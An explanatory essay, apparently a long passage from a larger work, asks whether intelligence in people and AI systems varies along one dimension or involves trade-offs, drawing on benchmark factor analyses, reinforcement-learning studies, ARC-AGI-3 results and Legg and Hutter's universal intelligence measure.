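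A more direct test would give many people of the same age an ordinary set of mental tests along with tasks that score how well they explore. If a common cause affects all thinking, the exploration scores should rise with the rest. If process overlap theory is right, they should rise together mainly when exploring requires executive control. Gopnik's prediction that people who hold their beliefs loosely will do worse on IQ tests implies a negative correlation, at least on tasks with an unusual rule. If the correlation were positive, she could still argue that differences in resources were hiding a trade-off, but she would need an experiment to show it.

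## Whether AI systems vary along one dimension

Researchers can also use factor analysis on AI systems, with language models and benchmarks replacing people and mental tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks scored in the same way for every model. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at history and programming, their scores also form a positive manifold.

Early studies found that language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but disagreed about how many factors are needed to describe this pattern. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variance: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). Ilić and Gignac (2023),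 in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance, more than it usually does in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance among 156 models.

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. Two of Ilić and Gignac's tests covered European and American history, and their scores correlated at 0.97, so they hardly count as separate tests. Longer tests also give more reliable scores, which raises the correlations. But even among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, higher than the 0.45–0.50 usual in people.

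### What changes when models take the tests

Ilić and Gignac's AI models ranged from about 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, to more than 200 billion. No adult has a brain even a thousand times the size of another adult's. Newer AI models also tend to have better data and more computing power. In terms of the model of acquisition and allocation, resources (R) vary enormously across these systems.

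Suppose release date accounts for 60% of the differences between models on each of two benchmarks. Suppose also that among models released at the same time, the two scores have a correlation of −0.3. Across all the models, the correlation is:

0.6 + 0.4 × (−0.3) = 0.48

Scores on the two benchmarks would look about as strongly correlated as scores on two human mental tests, even though among models of the same age, those that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other.

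Allocation (p) probably varies less among models than among people. Developers copy one another's methods, train on overlapping text from the internet and work to improve scores on the same benchmarks. Many models are also modified copies of a few others, and Ilić and Gignac had to remove near-duplicates from their original sample of 3,862 models. If developers all divide their effort the same way, comparing their models can't reveal a trade-off.

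One remedy is to compare models of similar size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did this statistically for 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negatively correlated. This suggests that differences in size produce part of the positive manifold, but not all. But models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of data, so the correlation among models with equal resources may be lower than 0.48.

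Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is mostly a stand-in for size. In an ordinary analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the explained variance. A model that included size gave two large factors, with 41% and 36%. But almost the same split appeared when Kearns left size out and only rescaled the scores to allow for floors and ceilings. The number of large factors therefore depends partly on how researchers treat the scores, and accounting for size isn't what splits the dominant factor.

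### One number for each model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model one number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. The expected score is then roughly:

1 / (1 + exp(−s(C − D)))

The table uses invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Model's index | Easy benchmark (D = 130) | Hard benchmark (D = 150) |
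|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |

Because every benchmark's curve rises with C, a model with a higher index should do better on all of them. The index therefore assumes that, apart from noise, a model that beats another in mathematics will also beat it in programming. Real models don't always fit this pattern, so Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might have 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. A highly specialised model may get a low general index even if it is very capable in its own field.

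The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's undated *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8 and o1, from December 2024, at 142.3. Its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* puts that model at 167. That is about 41 points above GPT-4, or about twice the gap between the two models that fix the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, much as it does with IQ.

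This is strong evidence that models have improved across many benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether they improved along one dimension, because the index would give each model a single number either way. Correlations between benchmarks are more informative. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which inflates these figures.

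### Does the general factor weaken over time?

Krakauer tried to separate the general factor from the effect of release dates. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96.

Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component, which is the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance, captured 90% of it. When he subtracted the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores, the share fell to 77%, but all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive. So a model that is unusually good at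 one thing for its release date tends to be good at the others too, unlike the models in the invented example.

Krakauer also divided the models into periods, this time using four of the benchmarks.

| Period | Number of models | Share captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
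| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers at first all improved their models by making them larger and training them on more data, so the models differed mainly in scale. Later, developers began to specialise. Some trained models to reason at length before answering, some divided models into parts that handle different inputs, and some relied more on tools such as code interpreters.

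The samples are too small to establish this. Krakauer shuffled the scores to see what chance alone would produce. With seven models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would capture 64% or more of the variance about one time in twenty, and more often with four models. No second component passed his test in any period where he could apply it, and he calls the two-factor pattern in the last period only suggestive.

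Benchmark ceilings could also produce a decline. By late 2024 the leading models were answering most questions correctly on several of these tests, so the remaining differences between them were small and partly noise.

Krakauer's evidence of trade-offs comes from subtracting the first component from all five core benchmarks and correlating what remains. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He concludes that knowledge trades off against programming, and school arithmetic against competition mathematics. But, as with people's test scores, subtracting a general factor itself creates negative correlations. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, the average correlation is bound to be about −1/4.

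In the remainders, school arithmetic correlated with programming (0.53) and competition mathematics with science (0.59), while arithmetic and science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). Krakauer interprets this as a division between carrying out procedures and reasoning, but it could also be a division between easy and hard tests. In the invented table above, the first 10-point gain in the index adds 23 points on the easy benchmark and 15 on the hard one, while the next adds 15 and 23. A straight line can't fit both curves, so it leaves remainders that look like specialisation even though a single number determined every score.

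### Epoch AI's second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* rescaled the scores in a way that reduces this problem. The first component captured about half the variance, and the second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on the second component if they were relatively good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the lowest included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

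This probably reflects what Anthropic chose to work on. The analysis describes each model's profile relative to its general level, so the pattern isn't evidence that improving a model at agentic tasks makes it worse at mathematics. A later Claude could improve at both and keep the same profile.

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The second dimension is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

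The contingent explanation is close to Gopnik's claim that intelligence is many capacities. But under this explanation, one company could still improve them all if it can afford the data and computing power, and the common factor would reflect developers' budgets.

### Forgetting

Researchers can train one model further and measure what it gains and loses, which can reveal trade-offs that differences in resources would hide in a comparison between models. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. The second round of training soon destroyed most of what the network had learned in the first, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

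Training a neural network on a new task can make it worse at an old one, because the same parameters serve several skills and training changes them to reduce errors only on the current examples. Suppose a network has two parameters, u and v. An old task requires u + v = 2, and the network has learned u = 1 and v = 1. A new task requires u = 0. Training on the new task alone changes u to 0 and leaves v at 1, so the network now gives 1 on the old task instead of 2.

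Yet u = 0 and v = 2 would solve both tasks, and the network would reach these values if its training continued to include the old task. It forgot that task because of how it was trained, not because the two skills conflict. A network with only u would have a true trade-off, because u would have to be 2 for one task and 0 for the other.

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Across 29 models, Burnell and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with language modelling. The table compares four versions of GPT-3 with tuned models of the same listed size. A score of zero is about average for the sample.

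| Parameters (billions) | Language modelling, original | Language modelling, tuned | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | −0.51 | −4.00 | −0.57 | −0.54 |
| 6.7 | −0.14 | −1.65 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| 13 | 0.10 | −0.99 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| 175 | 0.13 | 0.45 | −0.02 | 3.11 |

The three smaller models got worse at language modelling and hardly changed at reasoning, but the largest tuned model was better at both. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the smallest models may have too few parameters to absorb the new training without disrupting the old. The comparison is confounded, because OpenAI built the largest tuned model on one that had also been trained on a lot of computer code. Still, the negative correlation across the whole sample is misleading about the largest model.

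Other evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger networks forgot less when they had first been trained on a large, varied dataset. Yun Luo and colleagues found in 2023 that language models with 7 billion parameters forgot more than those with 1 billion while learning a series of new tasks. They suggested that the larger models' scores had further to fall because they started higher.

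Better training methods can reduce how much of its old ability a model loses when it learns something new. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, human feedback made the model worse on some standard language tests, but mixing in text from the original training removed much of the loss. Dan Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that a popular technique that restricts how far training can change a model made it forget less than full retraining did, but the model also usually learned less of the new subject. Practising old material eases this trade-off between learning and remembering, but it takes more computing.

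### More right first answers, fewer solvable problems

In another possible trade-off, closer to Gopnik's main concern, a model settles on good answers at the expense of unusual ones. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely.

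Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured the results with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary first-try accuracy. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 80% of attempts but never solves B.

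| Attempts allowed (k) | Average before training | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model does much better when each model gets only one or a few attempts, but the original model does better when they get many and there is a way to pick out the right answer.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The original models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. To check that the original models weren't just guessing, the researchers read the reasoning behind answers to 25 school arithmetic problems that one of these models rarely got right. For 24 of the problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer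 by valid reasoning.

Reduced randomness explains only a small part of the loss. Training makes a model's answers less varied, so Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the original's. This helped slightly, but the original still solved more problems when both had many attempts. Training had also changed which solutions the model could readily produce.

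However, the two goals may conflict less than the results suggest. With all six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 percentage points below the original's pass@256. A better algorithm could therefore raise first-try accuracy a lot using only solutions the original could already produce. The trained models seem to be well short of the point where improving one measure would require worsening the other.

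In distillation, a model learns from worked solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested beat the original at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combined distillation with reinforcement learning. It used repeated attempts to find problems that a model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all, provided guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose in models from three families. This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve, though the new solutions may have come from the teacher.

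Others dispute that a teacher is necessary. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that much longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks let a small model solve some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. Xumeng Wen and colleagues, also in 2025, objected that pass@k counts lucky answers as successes. When they counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead on competition mathematics even with many attempts. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, while Yue and colleagues judged it themselves, but for far fewer problems.

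In Yue and colleagues' tests, the effect persisted as model size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters. On one set of mathematics and science problems, the largest original model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The models are small by current standards and their training was short, so the result may not apply to the strongest systems. A developer can also keep both versions, using the trained one for quick answers and the original for problems where a program can check hundreds of attempts. This takes more storage and computing, but neither model has to do both jobs well.

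## Imitation and discovery in children and AI systems

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish between imitation and discovery, which they call innovation. Imitation passes on what other people believe, whether or not it is true, while discovery produces new knowledge through contact with the world. They illustrate the difference with exam answers. A student can answer a question by remembering what the teacher said or by understanding the subject well enough to work it out. Both methods may earn full marks, but remembering won't help with a question that no teacher has covered. They argue that large language models are excellent at imitation but poor at discovery, while young children are good at both.

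Gopnik applies her argument to AI mainly by distinguishing imitation from discovery. If they are different capacities, developers could keep making models better at imitation without making them better at discovery. But this would be a trade-off only if getting better at imitation made a model worse at discovery. Yiu and colleagues describe the two as complementary in human culture, because imitation saves people from discovering everything for themselves but would be useless if nobody discovered anything.

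### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with writing, print and libraries, which let people use information that others have gathered. They reject the common picture of these models as intelligent agents. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants. Cosma Shalizi, a co-author, writes on his website as CRS (2025) that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass from mind to mind. He calls language models a new form of information retrieval.

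Farrell and colleagues also compare the models with markets and bureaucracies, which compress a lot of information and lose some of it. A shopper can tell from the price that coffee has become scarce, without learning why. Similarly, a model compresses a huge body of text. Training makes it reproduce what is usual in that text, so Farrell and colleagues expect it to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones.

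Imitation and discovery could conflict. Suppose nine out of ten people who write about goldfish say that the fish forget everything within seconds, and the tenth describes an experiment in which they remembered something for months. A system that reproduces what people write will repeat the myth nine times out of ten, whereas one designed to find the truth should give the experimental result. A single system can still have both capacities, just as a historian can explain what medieval astronomers believed and also know that they were wrong.

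Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle build and revise its own models of the world, as humans do. But they wrote in 2025 that all such systems were still very far from human capacities, and that adding data and computing power to current designs wouldn't turn large models into agents. *AI as Social Technology*, from 2026, makes a similar point, calling it a category error to expect large models to develop into agents with motives of their own. Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, uses three stories, one about a digital child, to describe abilities that AI lacks.

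But calling something a cultural technology doesn't establish what it can do. Unlike a library, a language model can run experiments if programmers connect it to a game or a laboratory, where it can act, record the result and try something else. We have to test such systems to find out whether they discover anything.

### New uses for familiar objects

Yiu and colleagues gave 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults a series of everyday problems to solve without the usual tool. In one, participants needed to hold a hot cup of coffee but had no sleeve. They could choose a plant pot, which would work; a coffee lid, which goes with coffee cups but wouldn't help; or a succulent, which was irrelevant. In a separate matching task, they chose the object that went best with the usual tool. For the sleeve, the right answer was the lid.

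| Task | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the object that goes with the usual tool | 88% | 85% |
| Choosing an object that could replace it | 85% | 96% |

Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, did almost as well as people at matching. They did much worse than the children at finding a replacement and tended to choose the lid again. At least in these models, learning which objects people mention together wasn't enough to work out what the objects could do.

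This is another uneven profile and isn't evidence of a trade-off. The human results don't suggest one either, because adults were better than children at finding new uses, and the small difference in matching could easily be due to chance.

The models' results are out of date, since developers have released far more capable models. A current model that chose the plant pot might have been trained on descriptions of the experiment, so a fair repeat would need new problems.

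### Working out a machine's rule

Yiu and colleagues also describe experiments with a virtual version of the blicket machine. Children could try any blocks they liked, and even four-year-olds found out which were blickets and used them to turn the machine on. The researchers then described the children's trials to language models from OpenAI and Google and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models had difficulty working out the machine's rule from evidence that had been enough for the children.

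The models in this experiment didn't have to explore, because they received the results of the children's trials. Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 on language models that chose their own trials in a text version of the task. These models reliably found the single-block rule but often missed the combination rule, even when the evidence for it was equally good. Their answers were more like adults' than children's.

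GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up this expectation from their training text. If so, imitation made discovery harder, because the models absorbed adults' beliefs about how things usually work. This is decent evidence of a conflict between passing on knowledge and finding out the truth. But a strong expectation doesn't mean that the models have lost a capacity, just as it didn't for the adults in the original blicket studies. The bias shrank when the researchers had the models propose possible rules and eliminate those that contradicted the evidence, which took extra computing but no new training.

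### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

Language models have read so much that it can be hard to tell whether they have discovered something or remembered it. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026), Lidayan, Du and colleagues compared people with a different kind of AI system, reinforcement learning agents that started with no knowledge of the world. Both played Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, build tools and try to stay alive.

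Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint that the 26 children, aged 8 to 12, and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes. The players learned what the buttons did but received no goals and saw no score. The researchers counted achievements, such as building a tool, and measured how much of the map each player visited. They also trained 13 copies of each of three agents for a million steps. One agent got rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, one for reaching varied situations, and one mainly for the achievements.

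Adults did better than children on four of the five measures of exploration, although only 54% of the adults had played Minecraft before, compared with 77% of the children. On all five measures, adults also did better than the two agents with rewards for novelty or variety. Agents needed over 100 times as many interactions with the game as people did to reach a similar level.

These results are evidence against the idea that people get worse at exploring as they grow up, but Lidayan and colleagues left out children under eight because the game was too hard for them. The study therefore doesn't cover the ages at which children did best with the blicket machine.

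Another reason the agents learn slowly is that they start with no knowledge. A person who has never played Crafter still expects trees to provide wood. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people took about two minutes to finish a simple video game, but over 20 minutes to finish a version in which everyday knowledge did not help.

Lidayan and colleagues then asked what might motivate exploration. They calculated each player's entropy, empowerment and information gain. Entropy is higher when a player visits more varied situations. Information gain is based on the logarithm of one plus the number of times a player has tried an action in a given situation. The first try adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth only 0.10. A player can get high information gain by pressing every button in every situation, even if most of the presses do nothing.

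In the preprint, people with more achievements tended to have higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. In the 2026 version, all three were associated with more progress, although among children the association was weaker for information gain than for the other two. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, a 2023 workshop abstract on the same comparison, also reported positive correlations for all three. The finding about information gain therefore seems to depend on the details of the analysis.

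In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues take this to mean that players look for novelty early and control later. The pattern may partly reflect the game, because any player eventually runs out of new kinds of situation. But if people do change what they look for, they did so within 20 minutes, without needing a separate stage of life for each kind of search.

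Goals also seem to have helped the children explore, although Gopnik associates pursuing goals with exploitation. Lidayan and colleagues recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, the share of remarks that stated a goal, such as wanting to get a tree, correlated at 0.8 with average achievements per game. The sample is very small, and stating goals may have been a sign of skill rather than a cause of it.

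The study also found weak evidence of a trade-off between breadth (how completely players covered the easier achievements) and depth (how far they got towards the hardest ones). The correlation between the two was 0.51 among children and −0.27 among adults, though the adults' figure could be due to chance. Lidayan and colleagues think the weakest children did badly at both, while more skilled players had different styles. Large differences in general skill could therefore be hiding a trade-off among the children, as differences in resources hide one in van Noordwijk and de Jong's model.

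### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that makes tests of general intelligence for AI systems. Players aren't told the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, says players must explore, build a model of how the game works, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. These abilities are close to the ones Gopnik thinks children have and language models lack.

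The scoring rewards efficiency. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level a model solves is:

(human actions / model actions)²

The human action count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, and a model gets no bonus for using fewer actions. A model that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. ARC Prize planned to stop models at about five times the human count. With that limit, a total below 1% means that a model failed most levels rather than solving them slowly.

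All the leading models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, although people had solved all 135 environments. The best score was 0.37% in the first report and 0.50% after ARC Prize revised its figures. Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* was reporting much higher scores for a newer model. The table includes the setup because scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

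| Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | ARC Prize's official harness | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's official harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's harness, which keeps earlier reasoning | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's official harness | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, which keeps earlier reasoning | 99.9% |

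ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A news report by EconoTimes (2026) still gave the same two scores for the model at the end of October.

The claim that large models can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar world is no longer plausible. Yiu and colleagues allowed for this change by putting "(yet)" in their paper's subtitle. It is harder to judge Farrell and colleagues' claim that scaling current designs wouldn't produce agents, because developers have changed their training methods as well as adding data and computing power.

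### Exploring and remembering

Exploring helps little if the player forgets the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, which raised the score from 7.8% to 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

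So poor memory caused at least some of the model's apparent failure to explore. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all users and nobody developed them for the benchmark. The comparison also helps in studying trade-offs, because it changes the memory available to a single model. Better memory made this model much better at a task that requires exploration. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result for the adults who explored more broadly when their working memory was busy, since exploring more broadly doesn't always mean exploring better.

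A program can also do well at some of these games with little that resembles curiosity. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) built a program that does no learning, but maps the game states it has reached and systematically searches for new ones. On an early version of the benchmark, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than agents based on the leading language models of the time. However, the scoring rule penalises a program that tries too many actions.

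### Did the models lose anything?

Claude Opus 5 improved at ARC-AGI-3 without getting worse at two older ARC tests, which use fixed puzzles and need no exploration. According to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* in The Decoder, it scored 97.5% and 90.4% on the older tests, matching the previous best results.

Developers can also adjust how much GPT-6 Astra reasons before acting. In the Standard harness, raising this setting from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. Although each decision cost more, the total cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model solved the games in fewer actions.

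A trade-off could still exist, hidden by the newer models' greater resources. ARC-AGI-3 also gives a single score for both finding out how a game works and using that knowledge to win, so it can't show whether a model became better at exploring but worse at exploiting.

A better test would score imitation and discovery separately. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did something like this by letting people and models explore without rewards and then scoring their behaviour on a set of tasks. People did better than the models, but the models tested predate the gains on ARC-AGI-3.

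Tests of Opus 5 described in The Decoder show one sign of a possible loss. They used Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built around common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data about similar games, though nobody outside Anthropic knows what data the company used.

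If Ning is right, the training may have given Opus 5 strong expectations about puzzle games, like those adults have about the blicket machine. But this is one model's result on one game, so it could be noise. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on different amounts of puzzle data and giving them all the same unusual games. If the copies with more puzzle training did worse even with plenty of time and memory, that would be good evidence of a trade-off.

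### Choosing what to find out

Every ARC-AGI-3 game has a goal that its designers chose and that people have shown they can find. Children at play and scientists also have to decide what is worth finding out. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied this by leaving 13 agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for 30 hours without a task. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent could keep written notes from one hour to the next.

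One of the agents threw the rock, and a new cube appeared. It threw the rock several more times, counted the cubes after each throw and recorded that the rock could produce as many cubes as it needed. The agents couldn't see the simulator's code or use the internet, and nobody would expect a rock to produce cubes, so this is a convincing example of discovery through experiment. It also resembles the blicket task, except that nobody asked the agent to find a rule.

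The agents' notes helped them later. In a test that involved carrying objects to the highest peak, experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects, compared with 3.5 for new agents, according to elDiarioAR's *Una IA abandonada en una isla desierta virtual inventa sus propios juegos*. Cloos and colleagues also deleted individual notes. Agents did worse at a task when they lost a note describing a technique it required, and did better when they lost a note containing a false belief.

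It is less clear that the agents chose their own questions. A file described them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring, so the researchers supplied part of the motivation. Many of the activities also came from human culture, including basketball, bowling and pictures of constellations, so the agents may have been imitating people when they chose what to do, even if they discovered something by doing it. Eunice Yiu, lead author on *Imitation versus Innovation*, said the models in the island study might really have been playing, but that the study doesn't establish this.

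Choosing freely also let one agent miss a lot because, like the adults in the learning trap, it couldn't learn from what it didn't try. It spent most of its time making pictures out of cubes. It was the only agent that never recorded the combination of jumping and moving that let others climb, and it never got onto a raised platform.

### Learning from little data

GPT-6 Astra needed few actions to learn each game, but only after training on a huge amount of data. Researchers who train models on about as many words as a child hears estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much language, although children also learn from what they see and touch.

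Learning a new game quickly is therefore different from learning about the world from limited experience, and ARC-AGI-3 tests only the first. A child's advantage may be how little experience they need before they can make sense of a new machine. To test this, researchers could train a model on about as much language as a four-year-old has heard, then let it experiment with the blicket machine.

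## What trade-offs imply for superintelligence

Gopnik concludes from trade-offs between cognitive capacities that no single quantity underlies intelligence and that more intelligence is not simply more power. But a machine might surpass humans at everything even if no single quantity underlies its abilities, and a machine that is poor at most things might still be dangerous.

### Can one number measure many capacities?

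Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He pointed out that a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns. But we often give a single score to something with many dimensions. Although training for the shot put may make a decathlete slower over 1,500 metres, judges still add up the points from all ten events.

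Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a score of this kind for every possible agent. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything a computer could simulate that gives the agent observations and rewards, such as a board game. The score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum is over all environments. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but is not a practical test.

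The formula does not assume that an agent's success comes from any one thing inside it. It gives a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because chess is only one environment and not an especially simple one. Legg and Hutter note that Kasparov would still play well if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers intervened.

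A single measure can still rank agents despite trade-offs, but the ranking depends on how the measure weights different kinds of success. For example, Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn and keeps using it. Another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn on average, and then earns 1 per turn.

| Turns | Total for the agent that exploits early | Total for the agent that explores first |
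|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 36 |
| 640 | 576 | 576 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 936 |

To avoid choosing a number of turns, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. Each environment then determines how much early rewards matter. But we still have to weight the environments, and their weights depend on the programming language we use to describe them.

Suppose there are only two games, one with fixed rules and one whose rules keep changing. In one language, the fixed game takes 3 bits to describe and the changing game takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. In another language, the lengths are swapped.

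| System | Reward in the fixed game | Reward in the changing game | Score, first language | Score, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.106 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.091 | 0.128 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.142 | 0.147 |

A beats B in the first language and loses to B in the second. C dominates A and B, meaning that it is better than either of them at both games, so it beats them in either language and would do so with any positive weights.

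Legg and Hutter say that switching between reasonable languages changes K very little, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unreasonable choice can overturn the whole ranking. For any behaviour a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, there is a weighting that puts it almost at the top. Another weighting gives almost the lowest score to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the original weighting. They conclude that the measure is subjective. An agent's score also depends almost entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, although almost all environments take more, according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019).

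These results rely on contrived weightings, so they don't make ordinary rankings worthless. Ranking is difficult in practice because sensible people value capacities differently. Parents choosing a babysitter and a firm choosing an accountant may rank the same two applicants in opposite orders without either being mistaken.

### Being better at everything

We can rank two systems without agreeing on the weights if one dominates the other, but Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all environments. If two agents ever behave differently, we can describe an environment that leads them to the point where they differ, then gives one of them the maximum reward forever and the other nothing. For example, in a maze that rewards only left turns, no agent can outscore a program that always turns left.

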